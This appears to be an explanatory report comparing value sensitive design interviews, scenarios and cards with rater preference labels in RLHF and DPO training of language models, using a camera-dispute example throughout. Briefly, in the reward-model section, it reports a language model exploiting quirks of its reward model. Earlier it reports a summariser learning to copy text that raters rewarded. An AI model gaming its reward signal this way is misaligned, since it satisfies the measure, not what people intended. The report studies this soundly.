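# Stakeholder interviews and rater comparisons as sources of human values for language models

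## Two ways of asking people what an AI system should do

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, first learns to write by predicting how text continues. That alone does not make it follow instructions or avoid harm, so its developers train it further using people's judgments of what a good answer looks like. They commonly show paid workers two answers to the same request and ask which is better. Value sensitive design (VSD) is an older methodology from human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers. Its practitioners interview people about what matters to them and why. Researchers in both traditions speak of human values, but they record very different things.

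Suppose a retired woman asks a chatbot what to do about her children, who want to install a camera in her flat. She hates the idea, and they quarrel whenever they discuss it. The chatbot writes two replies. One is a plan for a month's trial of the camera, with a paragraph on how frightened her children probably are. The other is a draft of a short, friendly refusal for her to give her children. A worker who has never met her reads both and picks the refusal. The dataset now contains her message, the two replies and a label marking the refusal as the preferred one.

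An interviewer would begin with the same quarrel and ask her why she objects. Friedman, Kahn and Borning use a similar invented exchange to teach interviewing in *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*. An older person dislikes a video monitoring system, and the interviewer asks why. The older person is happy for the family to know that visitors come, because then nobody worries, but does not want them to know who the visitors are. When the interviewer asks why again, the older person says that they might have a new friend, which is not the family's business. The first answer reveals a conflict between the family's wish to know that all is well and the older person's wish to control some of the information. The interviewer learns from the second answer what privacy means to this person.

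If the woman in the camera quarrel gave the same answers, she would probably accept a device that told her children somebody was with her without showing who. Neither reply suggests this. The worker may well have picked the better reply, and the mark in the dataset is correct as a comparison of the two, but it can't record a third possibility.

### Values, preferences and the people concerned

Friedman and colleagues define a value as whatever a person or group considers important in life, with examples ranging from friendship and clean air to morning tea. *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods* (Friedman, Hendry and Borning, 2017) also defines values broadly, as what matters to people in their lives, but gives the most attention to moral concerns. The rest of this report uses "value" in this second sense.

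A stakeholder is anyone a technology affects. Direct stakeholders use the system or its output, while indirect stakeholders are affected without using it. Computerised medical records show why this distinction matters in VSD. Their designers often thought hard about the doctors, nurses and insurers who work with the records, but too little about the patients whose privacy is at stake. In the camera quarrel, the woman using the chatbot is a direct stakeholder, while her children and the new friend are indirect stakeholders.

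A rater is a person, usually paid, who judges model answers to produce training or evaluation data. Many papers say "labeler" or "annotator" instead. The rater in the example has no stake in the quarrel. A preference label records which of two answers to the same prompt a rater judged better.

Much of the technical literature uses "preference" and "value" interchangeably. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out how little the word "preference" implies. Mathematically, a preference is an ordering of two options. It may stand for a disposition to choose one of them, for liking one more, or for a considered judgment that one is better overall, but it doesn't include the reason in any of these senses. They therefore call preference a thin concept, in contrast to thick ones such as honesty, health or beauty, which both describe a thing and evaluate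 it.

They also propose a simple model of how the two are related. A person first judges each option by several values, then weighs those judgments against one another, and then decides. A preference label records only the decision. Anyone who wants to recover the values has to infer them from that decision, and different sets of values can lead to the same choice. The rater may have picked the refusal out of respect for the woman's independence, because the paragraph about her frightened children sounded preachy, or because the refusal was quicker to read. Sometimes weighing the judgments doesn't produce a ranking. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine a person choosing between a democratic country where they might be poor and a materially secure one without political freedom. That person may be unable to call either better, yet not think them equal.

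A preference label is evidence about a value, as a purchase is evidence about a taste. If many raters gave a thousand labels favouring replies that help people stand their ground, that would be decent evidence that they care about independence, but they could be responding to something else those replies have in common. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) met this problem in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, when they used raters' choices to train a model to summarise articles. The raters preferred the model's summaries even to reference summaries written by people. But the model had mostly learned to copy whole sentences from the article, and the raters did not prefer its summaries to those of a crude baseline that copied the first three sentences. The researchers had told raters to penalise inaccuracy but had not mentioned copying. They suspected that some raters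 looked for copied text as a quick check on accuracy, which would explain how raters who cared about accuracy taught the model to copy.

### Where the two methods came from

VSD is the older of the two by about two decades. The Value Sensitive Design Lab dates it to the 1990s, and the 2017 survey by Batya Friedman and colleagues dates it to the middle of that decade. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum had already made the complaint behind it in 1972, when he objected that technologists ask whether a thing will work, while an ordinary person would ask whether it is good. Friedman and her colleagues wanted a method for asking whether a product is good while it is still being designed.

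An early project studied cookies, the small files that websites use to recognise a returning browser. The team worked out what informed consent would require of a browser, then found that in 1999 the two leading browsers still accepted every cookie by default and told users nothing about possible harms. So they built new controls into Mozilla, an open-source browser. Later projects covered office displays, urban planning and implantable medical devices. Interviews are only one of the 14 methods in the 2017 survey and of the 22 in the 2026 edition of the field's standard book.

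Preference learning began with an engineering problem. In reinforcement learning, a program improves by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. Someone has to write the formula for that reward, and nobody knows how to write one for a robot that scrambles eggs. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, proposed learning the reward from people who recognise good behaviour when they see it. Akrour and colleagues (2012) and Wilson and colleagues (2012), among others, had tried this on small problems. Christiano and colleagues, at OpenAI and DeepMind, applied it to Atari games and simulated robots. Contractors read a description of one or two sentences, then watched pairs of clips lasting a second or two and chose the better clip in each pair. The researchers used about an hour of these comparisons to train a simulated robot to do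 a backflip.

The contractors could also mark two clips as equally good or say that they couldn't compare them. The researchers recorded ties in the database but left out pairs that a contractor couldn't compare. Leaving these out loses little information about backflips, but it matters more when the options are answers to a moral question, because being unable to rank them may be the most informative thing a person can report.

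Ziegler and colleagues, also at OpenAI, applied the approach to language in 2019. They argued that text was the natural next step because people often express complex information about values in language. Their raters, hired through the data-labelling company Scale AI, chose the best of four passages. Agreement was low even among the researchers, who understood the task well. They agreed with one another about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 25%, and with the hired raters 38% of the time on the sentiment of a text and 46% on summaries.

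*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) came three years later and set the pattern for chatbots. It describes InstructGPT, an adaptation of OpenAI's GPT-3. About 40 contractors wrote sample answers and ranked the model's outputs, mostly for requests that customers had submitted. The team used the rankings to train a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a single score, and then trained the language model to score well. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It worked very well by its own measure, since raters preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger.

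Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they had aligned the model to the stated preferences of mostly their own raters and researchers, "rather than any broader notion of 'human values'". The researchers wrote the raters' instructions and selected raters partly for agreeing with them on a test task. Raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time, but because of cost, only one person judged most of the comparisons, so most disagreements went unrecorded. Raters also could not see the setting in which a customer would use an answer.

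### What alignment papers mean by values

Few papers in the field that grew around this technique have been as careful. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, to find out what concept of value each one used. They found the papers by citation snowballing, following citations outward from four well-known works: the papers by Christiano and colleagues and by Ouyang and colleagues, and two from Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude. This gave 576 papers from 2016 to 2024. The team sorted them by number of citations, removed those that mentioned value alignment only in passing, and stopped at 94, partly for lack of time.

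Five of the co-authors then divided up the papers, with two reading each one, and answered a fixed list of questions about each paper. One question uses a distinction from anthropology between thin and thick accounts of values. They define a thin account as purely instrumental and calculative, while a thick account describes values within the society where people hold them. The table gives the main answers and three measures of how closely the readers agreed. Kappa and alpha both correct for chance agreement, so 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

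| What Smart and colleagues asked | Main answer | Raw agreement | Kappa | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the paper define or describe values? | 79% do not | 75.1% | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Are values preferences or principles? | 82% preferences, 9% principles | 85.5% | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| Are values measurable? | 90% treat them so | 88.8% | 0.54 | 0.27 |
| Does the paper state whose values? | 91% do not | 80.1% | 0.30 | 0.22 |
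| Is the account thin or thick? | 66% thin, 3% thick | 52.8% | 0.24 | 0.07 |

Smart and colleagues put average agreement at around 85% in their text, but the simple average across all fifteen items for which they report agreement is about 70%, and only three items reach 85%. Kappa can be misleadingly low when nearly every answer falls into one category, which may explain some of the low values. But on the thin-or-thick question, a version of kappa that adjusts for this problem is still only 0.06.

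The 82% is among the audit's firmer results. The 79% is less certain, though the readers still agreed on three papers in four. When choosing between "thin" and "thick", the readers could also answer that a paper gave too little information, and the published percentages appear to pool everyone's answers. If so, "thick" was such a rare answer that most of the disagreement must have been between "thin" and "cannot tell". It is therefore fairly safe to believe that thick accounts are scarce in this sample, but unwise to rely on the 66% figure. Smart and colleagues concede that such questions are hard to reduce to two or three possible answers, and they raise much the same objection to preference labels.

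The sample also limits the conclusion. Three of the four starting papers are landmarks of learning from human feedback, and a paper that cites them is more likely than most to treat values as preferences. Researchers who study values through interviews or public deliberation have less reason to cite them. The readers had also written the critique themselves and formed their hypothesis beforehand. The audit therefore describes the literature that builds on RLHF, up to 2024. Papers in that literature commonly substitute preferences for values, usually without a definition or a defence.

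That does not yet make interviews the better source. People give poor accounts of themselves to interviewers too, and detail is useful only if it changes what a model should do. The camera quarrel suggests three things to test. The first is reasons, because the woman's reasons pointed to a solution that neither reply contained. The second is context, meaning the circumstances under which her wish holds and the other people it affects. The third is dissent, meaning how each kind of record represents people who disagree with most of the others or cannot choose.

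A method could meet every other requirement and still be too slow. Contractors working for Christiano and colleagues took three to five seconds on average to compare two short clips. In one of the value sensitive design studies that Friedman and colleagues describe, each interview lasted 50 minutes, in which a contractor could make 600 to 1,000 such comparisons. Chatbot answers take longer to read than short clips take to watch, so the gap is smaller for language models, but it is still large. Speed matters because training can require many comparisons, and Ziegler and colleagues used 60,000 to train models for summarising alone.

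## How value sensitive design gathers values

The interviewer in the camera quarrel learned a lot by asking "Why?" twice. In a full VSD study, researchers ask many people that question as part of a prepared script, then spend months sorting the answers. VSD practitioners also use written stories and printed cards. These can bring out what the people affected by a technology care about, but only if those people take part, and designers often use them without those people.

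### Interviews

The method's full name is the value-oriented semi-structured interview. A researcher interviews one stakeholder at a time, using prepared questions but free to follow up on anything the person brings up. The researcher typically asks whether it is all right or not all right for the technology to do something, and why. For example, an interviewer might ask the retired woman whether it is all right for a chatbot to draft a refusal to her children without having heard their side.

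In the 2017 survey of VSD methods, Friedman and colleagues advise against relying on direct questions such as "What is privacy?" People have ideas about privacy that they can't describe on request, so it usually works better to ask about an invented case, an everyday event or something they have just done. But researchers who ask indirectly have to decide beforehand what counts as privacy, or they may not recognise it when someone describes it in other words.

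Interviewers also test how far a judgment extends. They may present two opposing views, each with a reason, and ask which is closer to the person's own. They may also repeat a question while changing one condition, such as how many people can see a piece of information. The woman might be happy for one daughter to know who visits her but not the whole family, which interviewers would not learn from a single question about sharing.

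### A camera over a plaza

Friedman, Kahn and colleagues (2006), in *The Watcher and the Watched*, used all these kinds of question in one study. It grew out of research on whether a large screen showing the view outside could benefit office workers as much as a window. The team put a high-definition camera on the roof of a university building, overlooking a plaza with a fountain, and showed the live picture on a 50-inch screen in an office below. Anyone working in that office was a direct stakeholder, while the people crossing the plaza were indirect stakeholders because they appeared on the screen without knowing it.

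The researchers first surveyed these people from a card table in the plaza, where they gave 750 passers-by a short questionnaire. It explained that a camera was showing the fountain live in somebody's office and that faces were recognisable. The first questions did not mention privacy. People circled any of twelve descriptions of how they felt, four positive, four neutral and four negative. They then said whether the display violated their privacy, chose between two opposing views of it, and judged seven places where the screen might be.

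The team also interviewed 120 people for about 20 minutes each, half of them men and half women. Thirty were in the plaza and 30 in the office with the screen. The other 60 sat in the same office without the screen and had to imagine it. Half of these 60 sat beside the real window and half beside a closed curtain. Most of the questions came from the survey, but the interviewers also asked people to explain their answers.

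*Coding Manual for “The Watcher and The Watched”* (Friedman, Kahn and colleagues, 2005) contains the 18-question script for the plaza interviews. The interviewer first asks whether the person is surprised and how they feel, and asks directly about privacy only if the person has not already mentioned it. The interviewer then presents two opposing views, one that the fountain is a public place where anyone can see you anyway, and the other that passers-by can't see who is watching and don't even know about the camera. Next, the interviewer moves the imaginary screen from an office in the building to a nearby apartment, to Tokyo, and finally to millions of homes, asking each time whether this is all right and why. The last question is about recording the picture.

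### From transcripts to categories

The interviews filled about 1,160 single-spaced pages. To compare the interviews, the researchers used qualitative coding, which means sorting passages into named categories according to written definitions. Four of the researchers met frequently over six to eight months to write a manual of these definitions using half of the interviews, and then applied it to all of the interviews. A second coder checked a fifth of the interviews.

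The researchers began by reading answers aloud and asking what kind of reason each contained. One person objected that the whole city didn't need to know what they were doing by the fountain, since they might be kissing somebody. The team took this to be about legitimate use, meaning whether the watchers had a good reason to have the information. Other people cared about staying anonymous. The researchers made both ideas subcategories of privacy, then looked for other kinds, such as control over information, and found some.

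Coders first record the person's verdict and then the reasons for it. The verdict can be "all right", "not all right" or "can't decide", and hesitant approval has its own code. Some answers are uncodable. Because "can't decide" counts as a verdict, undecided people stay in the data, whereas the robot clips that Christiano's contractors could not compare were left out.

The reasons fall into ten categories, and one answer can contain several:

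- personal interest, such as enjoying the view or not caring
- external sanctions, such as rules or other people's disapproval
- functionality, meaning how the screen compares with eyesight, windows and existing devices
- social expectations about what happens in a place such as a plaza or an office
- welfare
- privacy
- property
- informed consent
- fairness
- non-issue, for answers that deny there is any problem to discuss.

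The manual has strict rules for conditional answers. If someone said the camera was all right for security, the coder marked the answer uncodable, because the researchers had not proposed a security camera. If the person said it was all right *only* for security, the coder recorded "not all right". Both people approved conditionally, but the first answer is left out of the counts and appears only in the transcript. Coding an interview discards information too, but these researchers published their rules for doing so.

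### What the watchers and the watched said

Of the 750 people surveyed, only 22% said that the display violated their privacy, but 55% said that at least one of the seven screen locations was not all right. The 55% consists of the 16% who rejected every location and the 39% whose answer depended on where the screen was; the other 45% accepted all seven. Peter Kahn cited the 55% figure when describing the research in the University of Washington's *When it comes to privacy gender matters* (2006), a press release that also mentions a similar pattern in a follow-up study in Stockholm.

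Whether people objected on privacy grounds could depend on whether the camera was announced. Of the 165 people who saw a privacy violation, only 36% said it would still be one if a large sign announced the camera.

The table shows the percentage of people who said "not all right" to each location. Each group had 15 interviewees, so 7% is one person.

| Where the screen is | Survey, everyone | Men at the screen | Women at the screen | Men in the plaza | Women in the plaza |
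|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office with a window | 24% | 0% | 27% | 27% | 33% |
| Office without a window | 28% | 0% | 27% | 13% | 29% |
| One apartment near campus | 47% | 0% | 53% | 21% | 47% |
| One apartment in Tokyo | 46% | 0% | 53% | 27% | 50% |
| Thousands of local homes | 42% | 7% | 47% | 27% | 50% |
| Thousands of homes in Tokyo | 44% | 7% | 40% | 27% | 57% |
| Millions of homes worldwide | 43% | 0% | 47% | 40% | 50% |

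Men at the screen hardly ever objected. They did so significantly less often than women at the screen, and less often than men in the plaza. Women objected about as often whether they were at the screen or in the plaza. Friedman and colleagues suggest that women feel more vulnerable, for example to stalking, and keep that concern in mind even when they are watching. This is plausible, but the study did not test it.

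Men who only imagined the screen objected about as often as the men in the plaza. A designer who asked men about a proposed screen would therefore have predicted objections that the men using it did not make. Either group's answers could be the better guide to what men value. The men using the screen may have seen that the picture was harmless, or they may have stopped worrying about passers-by once they were enjoying the view.

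Nearly a quarter of these men said that the display violated people's privacy but, oddly, none said that it was wrong to show the plaza in the office. They apparently recognized that privacy was at stake but didn't think this made the display wrong. However, 53% of them objected to recording.

Among the people at the screen and in the plaza who objected to a location, 38% of answers on average appealed to informed consent, followed by functionality (34%), social expectations (30%), privacy (29%) and welfare (25%). The most common complaint was that nobody had told the passers-by or asked them. A sign or a way to opt out would partly address that complaint, but blurring faces would not, although it might satisfy someone worried about being recognised. The groups were too small for significance tests on the reasons, so the exact order should not carry much weight.

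The interviews also helped the researchers interpret a surprising survey result. They had expected a larger audience to bother people more, but among the survey respondents who gave mixed answers, 80% objected to a screen in one apartment near campus and only 66% to screens in thousands of local homes. One interviewee found a viewer in Tokyo less creepy than one near campus, because the person in Tokyo couldn't come to the plaza. The interviewee also suspected that anybody who wanted such a picture in an apartment had a motive. Friedman and colleagues suggest another explanation, that a larger audience includes more people who could help in an emergency. The questionnaire didn't include questions about reasons, so the survey answers couldn't have suggested these ideas.

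The 30 people interviewed in the plaza gave much the same verdicts as the 750 who filled in the survey. The two groups did not differ significantly, although with so few interviews only a fairly large difference would have shown up. The survey is the better tool for a designer who only needs to know the share of people who object. A VSD method called value dams and flows uses such figures to discard options that even a small minority strongly opposes.

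The study's sample has an obvious gap for understanding the camera dispute. Ninety per cent of the interviewees were between 18 and 25, and none was over 55.

### Value scenarios

A value scenario is a short story about a technology in use. Designers have long written scenarios that follow a user through a particular feature. In a value scenario, they also include people who never use the technology and describe what happens as it spreads and people's habits change around it.

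In 2010 Czeskis and colleagues wrote roughly 20 value scenarios about phones that let parents monitor teenagers. Friedman and colleagues reprint one of them, which features PhoneTracker, an imaginary app that lets parents read a teenager's messages and secretly switch on the phone's microphone. Paul, a widower, trusts his 14-year-old son Ben, but a colleague tells him that any parent who doesn't use PhoneTracker is negligent. Paul gives in and installs it. He learns that Ben has been telling him the truth, and also learns a good deal about Ben's best friend, whose parents probably know none of it. Then Ben catches him looking and throws his own phone away, and the two are never as close again.

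The friend is an indirect stakeholder, whom a study of the app's customers would miss. The colleague's remarks show how an optional product can change what other people expect of a good parent. No parent or teenager helped write the story, so it is not evidence that real parents feel as Paul does. It gave the researchers possible conflicts to explore in their later interviews.

Woelfer and colleagues had stakeholders write the scenarios in a 2011 study of safety among homeless young people. They asked homeless young people, service providers, police officers and other community members for a story, true or invented and of any length, about how a mobile phone could help keep a homeless young person safe. The researchers then identified the kinds of danger in the stories, what the phone was for, which of its functions mattered and whose safety was at stake. One young man wanted to record police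 officers who harassed him. A young woman described a use that a design team would have been unlikely to think of. She wrote that a hitchhiker with a phone to her ear is less likely to attract a dangerous driver, which would work even if the phone were broken.

Yoo and colleagues (2013) asked homeless young people, service providers and police officers to build mock-ups of a safer phone. Each participant then picked one of 11 stories from the earlier study and either changed the design to deal with it or explained why no change was needed.

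A designer could write a value scenario about the camera quarrel in which, after a few years, thousands of parents have the chatbot draft their refusals and thousands of children have it draft their replies. The story might follow a son who can no longer tell whether his mother is annoyed with him. Neither of the two replies the rater compared would raise this problem, because it arises only when many people use the chatbot in the same way.

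### Envisioning Cards

The Envisioning Cards are a printed set of prompts for thinking about a technology's effects. The first edition, from 2011, had 32 cards in four suits: stakeholders, time, values and pervasiveness. Each card has a title and a photograph on one side, and a theme with a short design activity on the other. In 2018 the developers added 13 cards in a fifth suit, called multi-lifespan, for problems that take longer than a lifetime to solve, such as recovery from genocide.

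Friedman, Nathan and colleagues (2024), in *Envisioning Cards*, combined the two sets in a second edition, which anyone can download and print. It has 42 cards, three fewer than before, although the developers say they kept all the earlier ones. The missing three are probably duplicates, since all the suits now share one "Create your Own" card. The text has changed slightly, and some examples of stakeholders are now nonhuman, including humpback whales and the oceans.

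Suppose the team behind the chatbot draws the card titled "Indirect Stakeholders". The 2017 survey advises listing as many groups as possible, then giving priority to those the technology affects strongly, especially where there is a moral issue, and to large groups it affects a little. The team might list the woman's children, her new friend, her carers, the neighbours the camera would film and everyone who receives a message the chatbot drafted. The woman's friend would rank high because the camera could expose a relationship that neither of them wants to discuss. The recipients of drafted messages would also matter because there would be so many of them. The team might then decide that the chatbot should ask what the children are afraid of before it drafts a refusal.

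This could improve the chatbot, but the team has only guessed what these people want. If the same card went to a group of older people and their grown-up children, their answers would be evidence of what some stakeholders think. Yoo and colleagues used the cards this way, alongside the written stories, in their sessions on safer phones. In either case the output is a list, a sketch or a changed design. To compare many sessions, researchers can code the notes and recordings as they would code interviews.

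VSD researchers applied these methods to artificial agents well before modern chatbots. Kahn and colleagues (2006) interviewed preschool children about a robotic dog. Freier (2008) had children play noughts and crosses with an on-screen character controlled by a hidden person, and asked them whether such a character deserved moral consideration. Participants in a 2011 workshop used the Envisioning Cards to anticipate the benefits and harms of persuasion profiling, in which a system learns what kind of appeal works on each person. The workshop is the closest of the three to current worries about chatbots, which are usually about how the machine ought to treat people. The interviews with children were mainly about how people see and ought to treat a machine.

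### Who decides what counts as a value

Le Dantec and colleagues objected in 2009 that a list of values drawn up in advance steers what researchers find. Friedman and colleagues give VSD such a list in their chapter on information systems, which defines 13 values that designers often need to consider, including privacy, autonomy, trust, informed consent, courtesy and calmness. They warn that the list is incomplete and leaves out values such as love, loyalty, compassion and friendship.

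These omissions matter in the camera quarrel. A researcher using the list would quickly notice a conflict between the mother's privacy and her physical welfare, but would find it harder to place what she owes to children who are frightened for her, or what they owe to her.

The plaza study gives the objection some support. Its coding manual includes a category for information that is private in itself. Friedman and colleagues found no example of it in their data but kept it as a standard case of privacy. They also acknowledge that when an answer could reasonably fit more than one category, their theoretical commitments and research questions influenced the choice. But people who accepted the screen mostly appealed to personal interest, to its similarity to windows and webcams, or to what anyone should expect in a public place, and none of these is on the list of 13. The researchers could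 find them because they built the manual from the interviews as well as from theory.

Questions can also steer people's answers. Friedman and colleagues concede that they asked about privacy and not about security, so their results may be an upper bound on people's concerns. But they point out that neither the recruitment nor the opening questions mentioned privacy, and that between 50% and 83% of interviewees, depending on the group, later said there was no violation. This is good evidence that the questions didn't force people to object, but weaker evidence against the possibility that people would have mentioned the benefits of a camera more often if asked about them.

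The 2017 survey is more cautious about lists of values in general than the early chapter was. Friedman and colleagues still think a list can help a team get started and can justify discussing values in a company that doesn't normally do so. But they accept that people can misuse it to favour the listed values over others that may be just as important, and they recommend using interviews, sketches and stakeholders' own scenarios alongside it.

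Part of the dispute is about whether any values are universal. VSD's founders make the empirical claim that some are, though they take different forms in different cultures. Their example is that Inuit families sharing an igloo have conventions that protect some privacy without separate rooms. If the founders are right, a list of values is a reasonable starting point, but researchers would still have to ask the people they study what privacy means to them.

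Another criticism is that researchers' own voices tend to dominate accounts of VSD work. Alan Borning, who helped write both the early chapter and the 2017 survey, made this argument with Michael Muller in 2012. The plaza paper is open to this criticism because it presents the interviewees mainly through short extracts chosen to illustrate the researchers' categories. Friedman and colleagues had anticipated a similar complaint in 2006. They wrote that narrative accounts suit studies of a few people, while finding patterns across 120 interviews requires systematic coding, and they accepted that coding would lose some of each person's story.

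The 2017 survey includes Borning and Muller's suggestion that researchers describe their own backgrounds and perspectives. Its example is a project on the Rwanda tribunal. The project team explained which members were North American academics and lawyers and which were Rwandan counsellors and interpreters, and stated that the work was independent of the Rwandan government. Another safeguard is to keep the designers' own values separate from those the project has promised to support. The designers of UrbanSim, a simulation for urban planners, leaned towards protecting the environment but had committed to treating economic development even-handedly, so they held regular design reviews to check that they were doing so.

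Asking stakeholders to write the scenarios gives them more control over the words, but the researchers still set the topic. Woelfer and colleagues asked how a phone could help keep a homeless person safe. One young man had to reject the question's premise to give his view. He said he didn't think phones kept people safe, because somebody who called the police about a crime might later get beaten up for it.

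## How raters' choices become a training signal

That young man could reject the researchers' question. A rater has far less opportunity to object, because raters are asked only which reply is better and training uses only their choice. Suppose the company behind the retired woman's chatbot trains it roughly as OpenAI trained InstructGPT. The label marking the refusal as the better reply then goes through several people and two models before it affects what the chatbot writes.

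### Hiring the rater

Ouyang and colleagues first recruited raters through Scale AI and Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and gave candidates a four-part test. Candidates flagged text that might provoke strong negative feelings and ranked several outputs for the same prompt, and the researchers compared both sets of answers with their own. Candidates also wrote replies to delicate prompts, which the researchers graded from 1 to 7, and said which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge for. The researchers asked this last question partly because the law did not allow them to hire by background. The final selection was subjective, but they looked for about 75% agreement with their own flags and rankings, and a writing grade of 6.

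A candidate who preferred compromise plans where the researchers preferred firm refusals would have done worse on the ranking part of the test. The test therefore favoured some views over others before labelling began.

At Anthropic, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, invited experienced American workers from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and later added freelancers from Upwork. They read samples of the workers' conversations with the model and selected people for writing well and varying their topics, not for agreeing with the researchers. They guessed that such people would also judge well.

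### What the rater sees and what the dataset keeps

The model writes several answers to the woman's message. InstructGPT's raters saw between four and nine at a time. They graded each from 1 to 7, ticked boxes for faults such as harmful advice, and then ranked the whole set, allowing ties between answers that seemed about equally good. They could skip a request if they couldn't tell what the user wanted. The reward model learned only from the rankings. Ranking four answers compares six pairs, and ranking nine compares 36.

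Anthropic's workers wrote messages to the model and saw two answers to each. They picked one, and the conversation continued from there, so a typical conversation produced about four labels. They could also indicate how strongly they preferred their choice. Bai and colleagues discarded the comparisons with the weakest preference and weighted the rest equally. So a worker who moderately preferred the refusal would have left the same label as one who found the camera trial appalling.

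### From choices to scores

The reward model is usually a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a score. Call the refusal A and the trial plan B, and their scores r_A and r_B. The Bradley–Terry model turns the difference between the scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

P is the probability that a rater picks A, and exp means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power in the brackets. If the scores are equal, P is 50%. As r_A rises above r_B, P approaches 100%.

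If 70% of raters prefer the refusal, the odds in its favour are 0.7 to 0.3. The corresponding score gap is the natural logarithm of those odds, ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. That equals roughly 147 points, by Bai and colleagues' conversion, on the Elo scale, which chess players use to predict who will win.

Only the difference between the two replies' scores matters. Scores of 0.85 and 0 fit the raters' choices exactly as well as scores of 10.85 and 10, so a high score does not mean that a reply is good in any absolute sense. The label would be the same if both replies to the woman were poor. Ouyang and colleagues therefore had to set the zero point themselves, and chose the average score of the sample answers their contractors had written.

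Most prompts have only one rater, so there is usually no 70% to work from. The reward model instead adjusts its scores to make the choices in the dataset as probable as possible, which means making this quantity, the training loss, as small as possible:

Loss = −average of ln σ(r_w − r_l)

Here r_w is the score of the preferred answer (w for "winner"), r_l is the score of the rejected one (l for "loser"), and ln is the natural logarithm. σ stands for the Bradley–Terry formula, so σ(r_w − r_l) is the probability the reward model gave to the rater's choice. The average runs over all the comparisons. A confident wrong prediction receives a much larger penalty than a less confident one, as the table shows for the two replies in the camera quarrel.

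| Score gap in favour of the refusal | Predicted share choosing it | Loss if a rater picks the refusal | Loss if a rater picks the trial plan | Average loss if 70% pick the refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.85 | 70% | 0.36 | 1.20 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 2.13 | 0.73 |

The average loss is lowest at 0.85, whether all the raters hesitated or 30% of them were firmly opposed. With a single label, a wider gap would always reduce the loss. But the model has to fit many thousands of other labels with the same internal settings, which limits the gap and favors patterns that hold across labels. It might learn that raters like drafts a user can send at once, and then apply this to answers no rater has seen.

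The scores predict people's choices reasonably well. Bai and colleagues found that, in comparisons kept out of training, the gap between two answers' scores closely matched the share of workers who picked the higher-scoring one. The match was best for reward models trained on helpfulness alone. Ouyang and colleagues divided their raters into five groups, trained reward models on the choices of four groups and predicted those of the fifth. The predictions were right 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for raters whose labels were used in training. The drop is small, but all five groups had passed the same screening test.

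### From scores to the chatbot's answers

In the last stage, the language model answers many prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The developers subtract a penalty from the score when the model drifts too far from its starting point. A number called β (beta) sets the size of the penalty.

They need the penalty because a reward model is reliable only for answers like those it was trained on. Bai and colleagues showed this by splitting their labels in half and training a separate reward model on each half. They then trained a language model to score highly on the first reward model and used the second to check the result. The two models' scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the first model's scores were higher, presumably because the language model had begun to exploit quirks of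 that reward model that had little to do with what raters liked.

In the best possible result of this training, the new probability of each answer is proportional to its old probability multiplied by exp(score/β). Suppose the chatbot was equally likely to write the refusal and the trial plan before training. If β is 1, a score gap of 0.85 makes the refusal 7/3 times as likely as the plan, which matches the raters' split. If β is 0.1, the refusal becomes about 4,800 times as likely, so the chatbot almost always chooses it over the plan even though only a moderate majority of raters preferred it.

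Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, used the same formula backwards. If scores determine the best probabilities, then a model's probabilities imply a score for each reply: β times the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term is the same for both replies, so it disappears when one score is subtracted from the other. Developers can therefore put the implied scores into the loss above and train the language model directly on the labels, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. In the camera quarrel, direct preference optimisation (DPO) would make the refusal more likely and the trial plan less likely than they were at the start, and the adjustment would be bigger if the model currently ranked them the wrong way round. Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO matched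 or beat the older method on controlling sentiment, summarising and short dialogue, using models of up to 6 billion parameters, which are small by today's standards. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also describes DPO training as simpler and more stable. Both methods learn from the same choice, so the rater's task does not change.

### Whose standard the rater applies

Raters read guidelines before judging anything. Suppose the guidelines say that the chatbot should always put the user's wishes before her family's. A rater who sides with the frightened children will still pick the refusal if she follows them. We can learn from her label how the company views family quarrels and that she read the guidelines, but not what her own values are.

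In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) call this approach prescriptive. Raters in a prescriptive design apply one view, which the guidelines spell out, while raters in a descriptive design give their own opinions, so the dataset works like a detailed survey. A social media company needs labels that follow its content policy, but a researcher studying what people find hateful needs raters' honest reactions. Problems arise when nobody decides which kind of data to collect.

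Röttger and colleagues tested how instructions affect raters' labels, using 60 people and 200 Twitter posts. They randomly divided the people into three groups of 20 and had every group mark each post as hateful or not. The first group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The second used detailed guidelines to judge whether the post met the criteria for hate speech. The third answered the same question as the second but had only a short definition. On average, pairs of people agreed 73.9% of the time in the first group, 93.7% in the second and 72.5% in the third. Members of the first and third groups also tended to disagree among themselves about the same posts. People given only a short definition seem to rely mostly on their own opinions, even when asked whether a post meets the criteria for hate speech.

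This matters for chatbots because their guidelines often mix the two approaches. InstructGPT's raters had long, detailed instructions, but the version for final evaluations told them to decide borderline cases by asking which answer they would rather receive themselves. The priorities also changed. Raters producing training data had to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness, while in the final evaluations truthfulness and harmlessness usually came first. Given the same two answers, a rater could therefore have picked a different one in each stage even if her own views had not changed.

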